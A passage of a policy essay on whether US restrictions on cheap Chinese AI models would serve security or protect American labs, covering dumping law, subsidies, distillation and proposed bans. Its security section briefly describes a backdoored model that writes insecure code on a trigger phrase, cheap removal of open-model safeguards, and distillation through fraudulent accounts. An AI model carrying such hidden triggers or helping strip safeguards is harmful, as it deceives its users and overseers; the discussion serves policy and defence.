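In September 2025 DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese labs, charged 3 yuan per million output tokens in China and 42 cents abroad, which was almost the same price at the exchange rate of about 7.1 yuan to the dollar. Alibaba's list prices that year for its largest Qwen models were higher in Singapore than in Beijing, which is the reverse of dumping. Prices change every few months, and big customers may get private discounts, so these examples do not rule out that some Chinese models are being dumped now.

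Charging all customers the same price would not end an American dumping case. The Commerce Department classes China as a nonmarket economy and normally disregards prices and costs there. Instead, it counts what went into a product, such as hours of labour and units of electricity, and values them at prices from a market economy at a similar level of development. A Chinese developer with equal prices could still have a dumping margin if engineers or electricity cost more in the country chosen for comparison than in China.

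Howell's argument about protected home markets fits AI poorly, because it depends on high prices at home and spare capacity. China is a difficult market for American labs, though partly because Anthropic chooses not to offer its services there. But Chinese labs are in a price war, and Chinese consumers have long been reluctant to pay for software, according to *China's cheap AI flood* by the consultancy Sinolytics.

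Chinese labs are also short of computing capacity. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling K3 because its computers could not keep up. Steelmakers dump to use spare capacity, but Moonshot was turning customers away. The shortage also suggests an ordinary reason to publish the weights, since other companies can then run the model on their own machines.

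### Below which cost?

Chinese models are cheap. In August 2026, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 cost $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $10 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 (Liu, 2026, *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*). But this price difference doesn't show that Zhipu was selling below cost.

Chinese developers keep their costs low in several ways. *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals* (Li, 2026) reports that leading Chinese models may cost about a tenth as much to train as their American counterparts. The research institute MERICS finds that many Chinese companies settle for decent rather than cutting-edge performance and focus on using less computing power. *Has the AI race shifted* (Shao and Graylin, 2026) argues that American limits on chip exports forced Chinese developers to design more efficient models.

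Whether the price covers the cost depends on how investigators treat training:

cost per million tokens = cost of running the model + (training cost ÷ millions of tokens sold)

Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and $2 per million tokens to run, and its developer charges $4.40 per million. If the developer sells 20 trillion tokens, training adds $5 per million, so the full cost is $7 and the developer loses money. If it sells 100 trillion, training adds only $1, so the full cost is $3 and the developer makes a profit at the same price. The Commerce Department's 1985 ruling on cellular phones raised the same problem, because it counted research costs against a few months of early sales.

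When a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can check what the model costs to run more easily than investigators could check what a Toyota cost to build. American hosts such as Groq and Fireworks sell access to open models without Chinese government subsidies. If they can match the developer's price and stay in business, that price probably covers the cost of running the model. The check is imperfect because the hosts may also be spending investors' money to win customers.

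Company accounts support the same conclusion. Zhipu and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish their finances.

| Company | Period | Revenue | Left after direct costs | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | 2024 | 312 million yuan | 56% of revenue | 2.96 billion yuan |
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | $53 million | 23% of revenue | $512 million |

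Both companies earned more from customers than it cost to serve them, but far too little to pay for their research. However, most of Zhipu's revenue came from installing models on Chinese clients' own computers, so its 56 percent is weak evidence about queries from America. Much of MiniMax's loss was an accounting charge on investors' shares. Still, the accounts support the chairmen's claim of heavy losses, and they suggest that the losses come mainly from developing models, not from charging less than it costs to run them.

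American labs also lose money. OpenAI's losses reduced the net income of Microsoft, a part-owner, by $3.1 billion in the three months to September 2025. If a fair price has to cover all research costs, American labs may be dumping their models on the rest of the world too.

### What the state pays for

The chairmen would answer that private investors cover OpenAI's losses, while the Chinese state helps cover Zhipu's. That is a complaint about subsidies, but countervailing duties, which offset subsidies, apply only to merchandise, like antidumping duties.

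The clearest example is electricity. The Chinese state pays half the electricity costs of some of the country's biggest data centres, provided they use only Chinese chips, according to *Why China's Affordable AI Is a Worry for Silicon Valley*, a Bloomberg article. If electricity makes up 15 percent of the cost of running a model, halving the bill lowers the total by 7.5 percent. GLM-5.2 is 56 percent cheaper than Claude Sonnet 5, so the subsidy could explain only a small part of the gap. Some of it may only compensate data centres for using Chinese chips, which need more electricity for the same work.

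Free or discounted computing could be worth much more, because chips are the main expense in training and running a model. State investment is harder to judge. Under American law, a government's share purchase counts as a subsidy only if a private investor would not normally have invested on those terms. Private investors in China and America have also bought shares in unprofitable AI companies, so the state's stake in Zhipu does not prove a subsidy.

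Some low prices have a commercial explanation. Sinolytics describes Chinese models as loss leaders for their parent companies' cloud businesses. Alibaba can give away Qwen and earn money by renting developers the computers to run it. American companies do similar things. Nvidia is expanding its Nemotron family of open models, hoping to sell more chips.

### What has hurt American developers

Chinese models have taken a large share of some kinds of use. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models, eight of the ten most-used models in the month to August 2026 were Chinese, according to Liu's figures. But American models still attracted more spending, and Chinese models led spending in only seven of nearly 30 task categories.

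Small imported cars in the early 1970s also made up a larger share of sales by number than by value. If Chinese models handle 60 percent of all tokens at $4 per million and American ones handle 40 percent at $10, the Chinese share of spending is only 37.5 percent. OpenRouter covers only part of the market, since many customers buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

The damage is probably greatest among smaller American developers. The Next Web's *The 'death zone'* (2026) uses Bloomberg's name for the middle of the market, where companies charge too much to compete with free Chinese models but don't have models good enough to command a high price. A ruling on injury could depend on whether the ITC treated these companies as a separate industry, a question similar to the one Toyota raised in 1980 when it tried to separate small cars from large ones.

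Lower prices can also count as injury. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its cheaper models, by 80 percent and the price of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20 percent. Anthropic dropped a planned price rise for Claude Sonnet 5. Liu attributes these decisions to Chinese competition, although falling costs and competition among American labs may also have contributed.

The cuts are good evidence that American labs had room to lower their prices. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80 percent, so if the new price still covers the cost of running the model, the old one was at least five times that cost. Even after the cut, DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost 60 percent less per task than Luna and scored only one point lower on a general index of ability, according to Shao and Graylin. A trade lawyer would count OpenAI's lost revenue as injury, but that revenue is also money its customers saved.

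The chairmen acknowledged in a letter to DoorDash that American companies may choose Chinese models for their abilities and "greater customization" as well as their lower cost (quoted in House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). A company can modify an open-weight model and keep its data on its own computers. The best American open-weight model ranked tenth in a comparison that the committees cited, behind six Chinese models.

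Federal policy also causes injury to American labs. The Trump administration had been restricting the release of leading American models, and CNBC reported in July that the administration expected to continue. Ball wrote in June (quoted in Willison, 2026) that labs have only a few months after releasing a model to earn back its cost before competitors catch up. Every week of delay shortens that period.

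If GLM-5.2 had a dumping margin of 100 percent, a matching duty would double its price to $8.80, still below the $10 that Anthropic charges. Some customers would switch to an American model, because the models do not perform equally well and may need different numbers of tokens for the same job. But many would have a reason to stay with GLM-5.2, and others would download the weights and pay no duty.

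### Could China raise prices later?

Stout argues that a dumping claim about free models "nearly defeats itself", because a lab that has given its weights away cannot easily raise prices later to recover its losses. Unlike a carmaker, which can stop shipping cheap cars, Moonshot cannot recall the copies of K3 on other people's computers.

The old weights also limit the price of new models. Suppose a company can do a job with a free model for $1 in computing costs, and a newer model does the job well enough to be worth 50 cents more. The newer model's developer can charge at most $1.50, even if it has no other competitor. Chinese developers also compete with one another, so the first to raise prices would lose customers to the rest.

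The chairmen answer that customers need updates. A developer could stop publishing weights or change the licence for its next model, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. Free models would then fall behind year by year, and companies that had built products around them would have to pay or switch.

How much customers would pay depends on how hard it is to switch. DoorDash told the committees that replacing a Chinese model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses almost immediately. In six months, a supplier could extract some money from a customer, but probably not enough to repay years of losses. American competitors would also have to be gone by then. bturtel, in *Flooding the AI Frontier*, doubts that China could drive them out, because the American technology giants have other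 large sources of income to pay for AI.

A government might accept losses that a company would not. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Economic Warfare & Chinese AI* describes the effect as "a bit like product dumping", but permanent. In its account, China hopes to slow American labs by removing the profits that fund their research. Beijing would not need to raise prices later, since weakening them would be enough of a gain. This is the most coherent version of the charge, and Stout's objection does not apply to it.

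The evidence is mixed. The State Council's policy shows that Beijing wants Chinese models to spread, but not that it planned losses to harm American labs. Shao and Graylin say that private companies turned to open weights because they lacked chips, and that publishing the weights drew in outside researchers and shifted the cost of running the models to foreign hosts. The Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) offers five explanations and stresses that several may be true at once. A company may release a model to attract customers while officials welcome it for strategic reasons.

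### The charge of copying

The American government's best-documented complaint is about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. Labs often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but the dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model without permission.

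Anthropic said that three Chinese labs, including Moonshot, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency alleged that six leading Chinese developers had run such distillation campaigns, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

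The allegations are specific and come from several agencies as well as a competitor, but they do not establish how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from copying. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion, whereas developers train large models on trillions. However, a model can learn far more per token from a stronger model's answers than from ordinary web pages, so a small share of the data could account for a larger share of the improvement.

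Some Chinese labs also buy training data from American data-labelling companies. The House committees cite a Forbes report that these sales total about $500 million a year.

Defenders of open models mostly dispute the remedy. More than 200 AI and technology companies signed a letter calling for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against such copying instead of broad restrictions, according to Sobolik, who criticizes the letter. Stout argues that Anthropic is best placed to stop distillation because it can see who opens accounts, how they pay and what they ask. Shao and Graylin note that Sacks and another investor, David Friedberg, have compared distillation with Google's early use of Yahoo's search results. The comparison does not rebut the charge of fraud, because the complaint is partly about fake accounts.

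Distillation also weakens the claim that Chinese prices are below cost. A lab that copies abilities from Claude spends less on research, so it can charge a low price without making a loss. If copying explains most of the price gap, the right remedy is to punish the fraud or collect damages for it. A dumping duty would target low prices rather than the copying, and it would fall on Chinese developers that had copied nothing.

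## What restricting Chinese AI models would protect

By late November 2026 no federal rule stopped a private American company from using a Chinese AI model. The government had banned one Chinese developer's products from its civilian agencies and was considering broader measures. Some of these measures would mainly reduce security risks, while others would mainly shield American AI companies from cheap competition.

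### Orders, bills and plans

| Date | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Make American hosts of Chinese models liable for security breaches | Considered |
| 2025–26 | Put more Chinese AI labs on a trade blacklist, the Entity List | Considered; no listing over distillation by mid-October 2026 |
| July 2026 | Ban DeepSeek from civilian federal agencies | In force |
| September 2026 | Warn about Chinese distillation of American models | Published as advice |
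| September 2026 | Promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones | Bill in Congress |
| October 2026 | Ban Chinese models from the whole federal government | Bill in the House |
| October 2026 | Ban ten Chinese developers' models from the Defense Department | Part of a Senate bill |
| November 2026 | Make companies disclose their use of Chinese models | Under discussion |

The Department of Homeland Security issued the DeepSeek order in late July and made it public on 19 October, according to *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026). Agencies must remove DeepSeek's products and any other company's products developed with DeepSeek. The order does not cover other Chinese developers. In September a government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, although the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology.

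The bills would go further. The China FIREWALL Act, which two House members introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from using AI models made by "foreign entities of concern", or software that relies on them (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Section 1651 of the Senate's annual defence bill names ten Chinese developers, including Alibaba and Moonshot, and covers "derivative" models that other companies have built from theirs. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill and a Senate committee had passed another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The bill on American open models was advancing in early September (The Star, 2026, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*). Any bill that Congress does not pass before the new Congress meets in January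 2027 will lapse.

The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations to which Americans need a licence to export certain goods and technology. In 2025 the department considered adding several Chinese AI labs. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) said this would effectively cut off American access to their models. MEXC's *U.S. Holds Off Blacklisting DeepSeek and 100+ Chinese Firms Despite Security Concerns* (2026), a second-hand report, says that a committee of several agencies had approved DeepSeek's listing by June 2026 but the department had not published it. Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (24 July 2026) said new listings seemed certain, but none over distillation had followed by mid-October.

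Putting a developer on the export-control list might scare American companies away from it, but the list restricts what Americans send abroad, so it is an odd tool for limiting imports. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* calls using export controls on imports puzzling. Zhipu is already on the list, but anyone can still download the weights of its newest model.

The White House has declined to restrict open models in general. Its framework for dealing with AI labs before they release powerful models explicitly does not limit open models already released, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). In November officials were discussing a milder step: requiring companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, which might embarrass them into stopping. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to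 disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reported that officials wanted to discourage such use without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support.

### Who wants what

The chairmen of the two House committees want to restrict Chinese models and replace them with American ones. The 12 recommendations in their November report include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The chairmen also asked President Trump to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing resources and to have agencies use their products (The Jerusalem Post, *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*). They made the request hours after Trump returned from friendly talks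 with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

American labs have pressed mainly for action on distillation. Anthropic objects when competitors use it to acquire another lab's abilities quickly and cheaply, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*. The NSA, CISA and FBI support the complaint in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which calls such campaigns "the core" of the Chinese companies' development strategy. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) that Kimi K3 came too close to the best American models for distillation alone to explain its performance.

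The labs also have a commercial interest in limits on Chinese models. In July OpenAI and Anthropic were under financial pressure ahead of expected stock market listings, according to TechCentral.ie's *US v China*. That month Dean Ball of OpenAI predicted that the government would use official warnings to discourage companies from using Chinese models. Will Manidis, a technology entrepreneur, called this protectionism. Ball clarified that he was not recommending such warnings.

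Ball's distinction is fair, since people often predict policies they do not support. But Manidis's objection still applies to the policy. In 1980 the UAW and Ford had to show the ITC how much imports had hurt their industry, and they lost. An official warning could move customers from Moonshot to OpenAI without anyone having to prove injury, dumping or even a fault in the model. Officials had previously considered issuing one as a joint advisory from the National Security Agency and the White House's cyber director, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*. The disclosure plan would work similarly.

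Companies that use Chinese models reply that they control the risks. Airbnb told Reuters that it uses mostly American models. It said that approved American providers run its few Chinese ones and keep its data separate. Reuters' parent company, Thomson Reuters, uses a version of Alibaba's Qwen that it has "substantially retrained" and runs on its own infrastructure.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, advocates open models and said that American companies should "absolutely" be allowed to use Chinese ones. The spread of open models also helps Nvidia sell chips. David Sacks wrote that "the Kimi Panic needs to stop" and warned against unnecessary rules. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* takes a middle position, favouring testing, common standards and targeted limits.

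Chinese officials call the DeepSeek ban an abuse of national security. *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that the commerce ministry promised "all necessary measures" against actions that cause substantive harm. Moonshot denies distilling K3 from other models. Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher, thinks Anthropic's Fable 5 came out too late to have contributed much to K3's training. Beijing's complaint about politicised trade is harder to accept, because in mid-October it proposed its own limits on exporting some advanced AI models.

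### Security and commerce

The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), which announced the House inquiry in April, gave its subject as national security and cybersecurity. By 31 July, the committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) had added "economic security". The addition does not make the security concerns a pretext, but security and economic concerns call for different remedies. A model with a hidden fault is dangerous at any price, whereas one that is merely cheap harms the companies competing with it and benefits their customers.

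The security argument has three parts: hidden behaviour, misuse and dependence.

**Hidden behaviour.** The DeepSeek order cites servers in China and the possibility that Chinese authorities could reach sensitive American data. That is a good reason not to send government documents to DeepSeek's own service, but it applies much less to a copy running on an American computer with no connection to China. However, running the model locally does not remove hidden behaviour its developer trained into it. A developer could, for example, train a model to write secure code except when a certain phrase appears in the request.

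Such a fault would be hard to find. If the trigger is a three-word sequence from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are a trillion possible triggers, and a million different random guesses would have a one-in-a-million chance of including the right one. Testers can do better by guessing what an attacker would choose, but they cannot rule out a trigger. The House Committee on Homeland Security is therefore right that ordinary evaluations may miss important differences in behaviour. This is a stronger reason to keep Chinese models away from power grids and military systems than to stop a delivery company from using one to sort photographs of menus.

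**Misuse.** Criminals and hostile governments can use an open-weight model to find and exploit faults in software. On 23 July British and American government testers reported that Kimi K3 was well behind other leading models at hacking, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). But in September an American lab reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which its maker had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The lab may be a competitor of Zhipu, but a federal standards agency also called the model the most capable open-weight model at cyberattacks so far. Someone with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing can remove the model's safeguards.

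The House committees also cite break-ins at several large South Korean banks in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. But a ban on commercial use in America would not have prevented these attacks, because criminals can download the model anywhere. It could also hurt defenders by stopping them from using the same models to find faults in their own software. The risk has little to do with where a model was made, since an American open-weight model with the same abilities would be just as useful to a criminal.

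**Dependence.** Beijing's proposed export limits make it more plausible that American companies could lose access to new Chinese models. Their existing copies would keep working, so a cut-off would be less sudden than the loss of an imported part. Relying on a single American lab carries the same kind of commercial risk, but without the danger that a foreign government might use that dependence as leverage.

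### Which measures improve security without sheltering incumbents?

A rule protects incumbents least when it applies to American and Chinese models alike. The government could test all models for hacking ability and hidden behaviour, publish the results, and bar any model that fails from sensitive systems. A model's origin could still count, since a developer that answers to Beijing may have more reason to hide something. But with the results public, customers could see how much of a restriction was based on the tests and how much on the developer's nationality.

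The House committees also want an AI "bill of materials", a list of the models inside a software product. If researchers find a fault in a version of Qwen, a hospital could check its list to see which products to fix. This would work best if the list covered models from every country. The disclosure plan under discussion in November would instead require public notices about Chinese models only. Customers would learn where a model came from but not whether it was dangerous, so the plan might shift sales to American labs without making anyone safer.

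The security case is stronger for banning Chinese models from military systems and the controls of power stations. A hidden fault there could do serious harm, and these uses are a small part of the market. Rules on derivative models make such bans much broader. The Senate bill covers models whose weights or training data come substantially from a listed developer, even after another company has retrained them. Without such a clause, a supplier could rename a Chinese model and sell it to the Pentagon. But "substantially" is hard to measure. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model by further developing a version of Kimi. There is no accepted way to measure how much of Composer 2 is still Chinese, whereas regulators could have measured a car's American content under the local-content bills of the 1980s.

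The 2025 liability proposal would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. This could have amounted to a ban, because no host can honestly guarantee that a model contains no hidden trigger, and few would accept unlimited liability for one. Requiring every host to take reasonable care, whatever the model's origin, would protect customers and restrict competition less.

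Labs can also protect themselves from copying without restricting their customers' choice of models. Anthropic now limits suspicious accounts and hides more of how Claude reaches its answers. In October it said these new defences had cut the usable reasoning a copier could extract from Claude by 90 to 99 percent. These figures are the company's own, and it acknowledged lost sales and disruption for some legitimate users. Sacks suggested that such defences reduce the need for the government to step in.

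### How models differ from cars

The export limit of 1981 was easy to check, because Japan's trade ministry could count cars as they left the country. An American company that has downloaded a model can copy it thousands of times without telling anyone. The US government could limit payments to Chinese developers or forbid large American hosts to offer their models, but it could not limit the number of copies. Beijing's proposal is the nearest equivalent to the export limit, because the exporting government would decide which new models leave the country. If Chinese labs then stopped publishing their best weights but still sold access, Americans who now use those models for free might have to pay the labs. That would give the labs some of the benefit that quota rent gave Japanese carmakers.

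Most Toyota buyers were consumers, but the buyers of AI models are often producers themselves, and some compete with the labs that a ban would protect. Anysphere's coding tool, Cursor, competes with products from OpenAI and Anthropic. If Anysphere could no longer build on Kimi, it might have to pay those competitors more. A ban would also put American companies that use AI at a disadvantage against foreign rivals. A travel company in Spain could keep using Qwen while Airbnb paid for a more expensive model. The 1991 duty on flat screens similarly raised costs for computer makers in America but not for those in Ireland.

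Running a Chinese model on American computers brings some of the business to America, as building Hondas in Ohio did. But Honda owned its plant, took nearly three years to open it and employed thousands of people there. An American host can add a model to computers it already has, usually pays the Chinese developer nothing and needs few extra workers. The most skilled work, designing and training the next model, stays in China, much as Howes expected most car design to stay in Japan. Open weights do let American companies study and improve the model, whereas General Motors needed a joint venture to learn how Toyota ran a factory.

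Campaigners against Japanese cars also appealed to national security, but they argued that America needed its own factories in case of war, not that the cars themselves were dangerous. With AI models, some of the danger may come from the product itself. Restricting Chinese models can therefore serve a real security purpose even when it also benefits American labs, whereas limits on Japanese cars rarely served one.

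### Who would gain and who would pay

A commercial ban would help OpenAI, Anthropic and smaller American developers at their customers' expense. Suppose American companies run 100 trillion tokens a year through Chinese models on American hosts, at $4 per million, and the cheapest suitable American model costs $10. After a ban they move 60 trillion tokens to the American model and give up the other 40 trillion, because that work is not worth $10 per million to them. If each model costs $4 per million to run, the yearly effects are:

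| Group | Gain or loss |
|---|---|
| Companies that switch | −$360 million |
| Companies that give up some uses | −$120 million |
| American labs | +$360 million |
| The United States as a whole | −$120 million |

The companies that switch pay $6 more per million tokens. The uses they give up were worth between $4 and $10 per million, so the average loss is about $3 per million. Unlike the quota rent of the 1980s, the extra $360 million stays in the country. The American labs could spend it on research, and they are more likely to do so than General Motors was because they already spend heavily on new models.

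The table leaves out the labs' existing customers. Cheap Chinese models appear to have pushed OpenAI and Anthropic to hold down their prices in the summer of 2026, and a ban would remove much of that pressure. If the labs already sold 200 trillion tokens a year and raised their prices by $1 per million, those customers would pay another $200 million a year. American companies that host Chinese models would lose business too, and China might retaliate against American exporters outside the AI industry.

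The House Select Committee on China said the inquiry had examined whether Americans must choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. A ban would leave many Americans with only the expensive ones until better American open models appeared. It would also be hard to enforce. Large companies would probably obey, since they have lawyers and auditors, but a small company could rename a downloaded model and keep using it.

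A procurement rule costs much less because it covers only what the government buys. Taxpayers would pay somewhat more for software in return for lower security risks. The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) suggests that some of the cost would still spread to private customers. Suppose a software company saves $2 million a year by using Qwen and earns $5 million from federal agencies. If it cannot afford to maintain two versions of its product, it will drop Qwen for everyone. A large supplier can afford two versions more easily, so the rule would favour big contractors over small ones. American AI labs would gain some sales, but they would still have to compete with Chinese models for private customers.

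A subsidy for American open models would benefit the companies that use them, at taxpayers' expense. It would not raise the price of Chinese models or forbid anyone to use them. It could reduce dependence on China and give agencies an alternative from a more trusted source. But it would do nothing about misuse, and could make it worse if the government paid for the release of a model as capable at hacking as Zhipu's. Foreigners, including Chinese developers, could also download the subsidized models. If the models were free abroad, other countries could accuse the United States of dumping on the same grounds that Americans now use against China.

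Some of the money might also pay for work that companies would do anyway. Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American startup that released its first open-weight model, Beam, in early October. Federal help would add most where companies have the least to gain, for example in testing models for hidden behaviour or adapting them for hospitals and local governments. Among the incumbents, OpenAI and Anthropic would have the most to lose from the subsidy, because a good free American model would compete with their paid ones just as a Chinese one does.
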